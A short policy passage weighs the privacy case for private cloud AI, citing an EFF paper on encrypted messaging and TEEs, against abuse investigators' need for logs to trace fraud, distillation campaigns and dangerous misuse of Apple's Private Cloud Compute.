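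Some privacy advocates think even trusted hardware isn't enough. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, starts from the assumption behind encrypted messaging that only the participants can read a conversation. A cloud assistant that summarises the conversation adds a server that must also read it, however briefly.

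Abuse investigators object that deleting records also destroys evidence. Anthropic, for example, found distillation campaigns by comparing activity across many accounts, which an investigator at Apple couldn't do. If a fraud victim reported a message that Apple's model had written, the investigator couldn't look up who requested it or find similar messages sent to other victims.

How much the loss of evidence matters depends on what the model can do and who can write its prompts. Logs from a model that only summarises a user's own email would be of little use to an investigator but very useful to a thief. Losing the logs is more serious when the model can plan a cyberattack or help with dangerous biology. Opening Private Cloud Compute to outside apps also makes the loss more serious for Apple, because those apps can send prompts that Apple didn't write.
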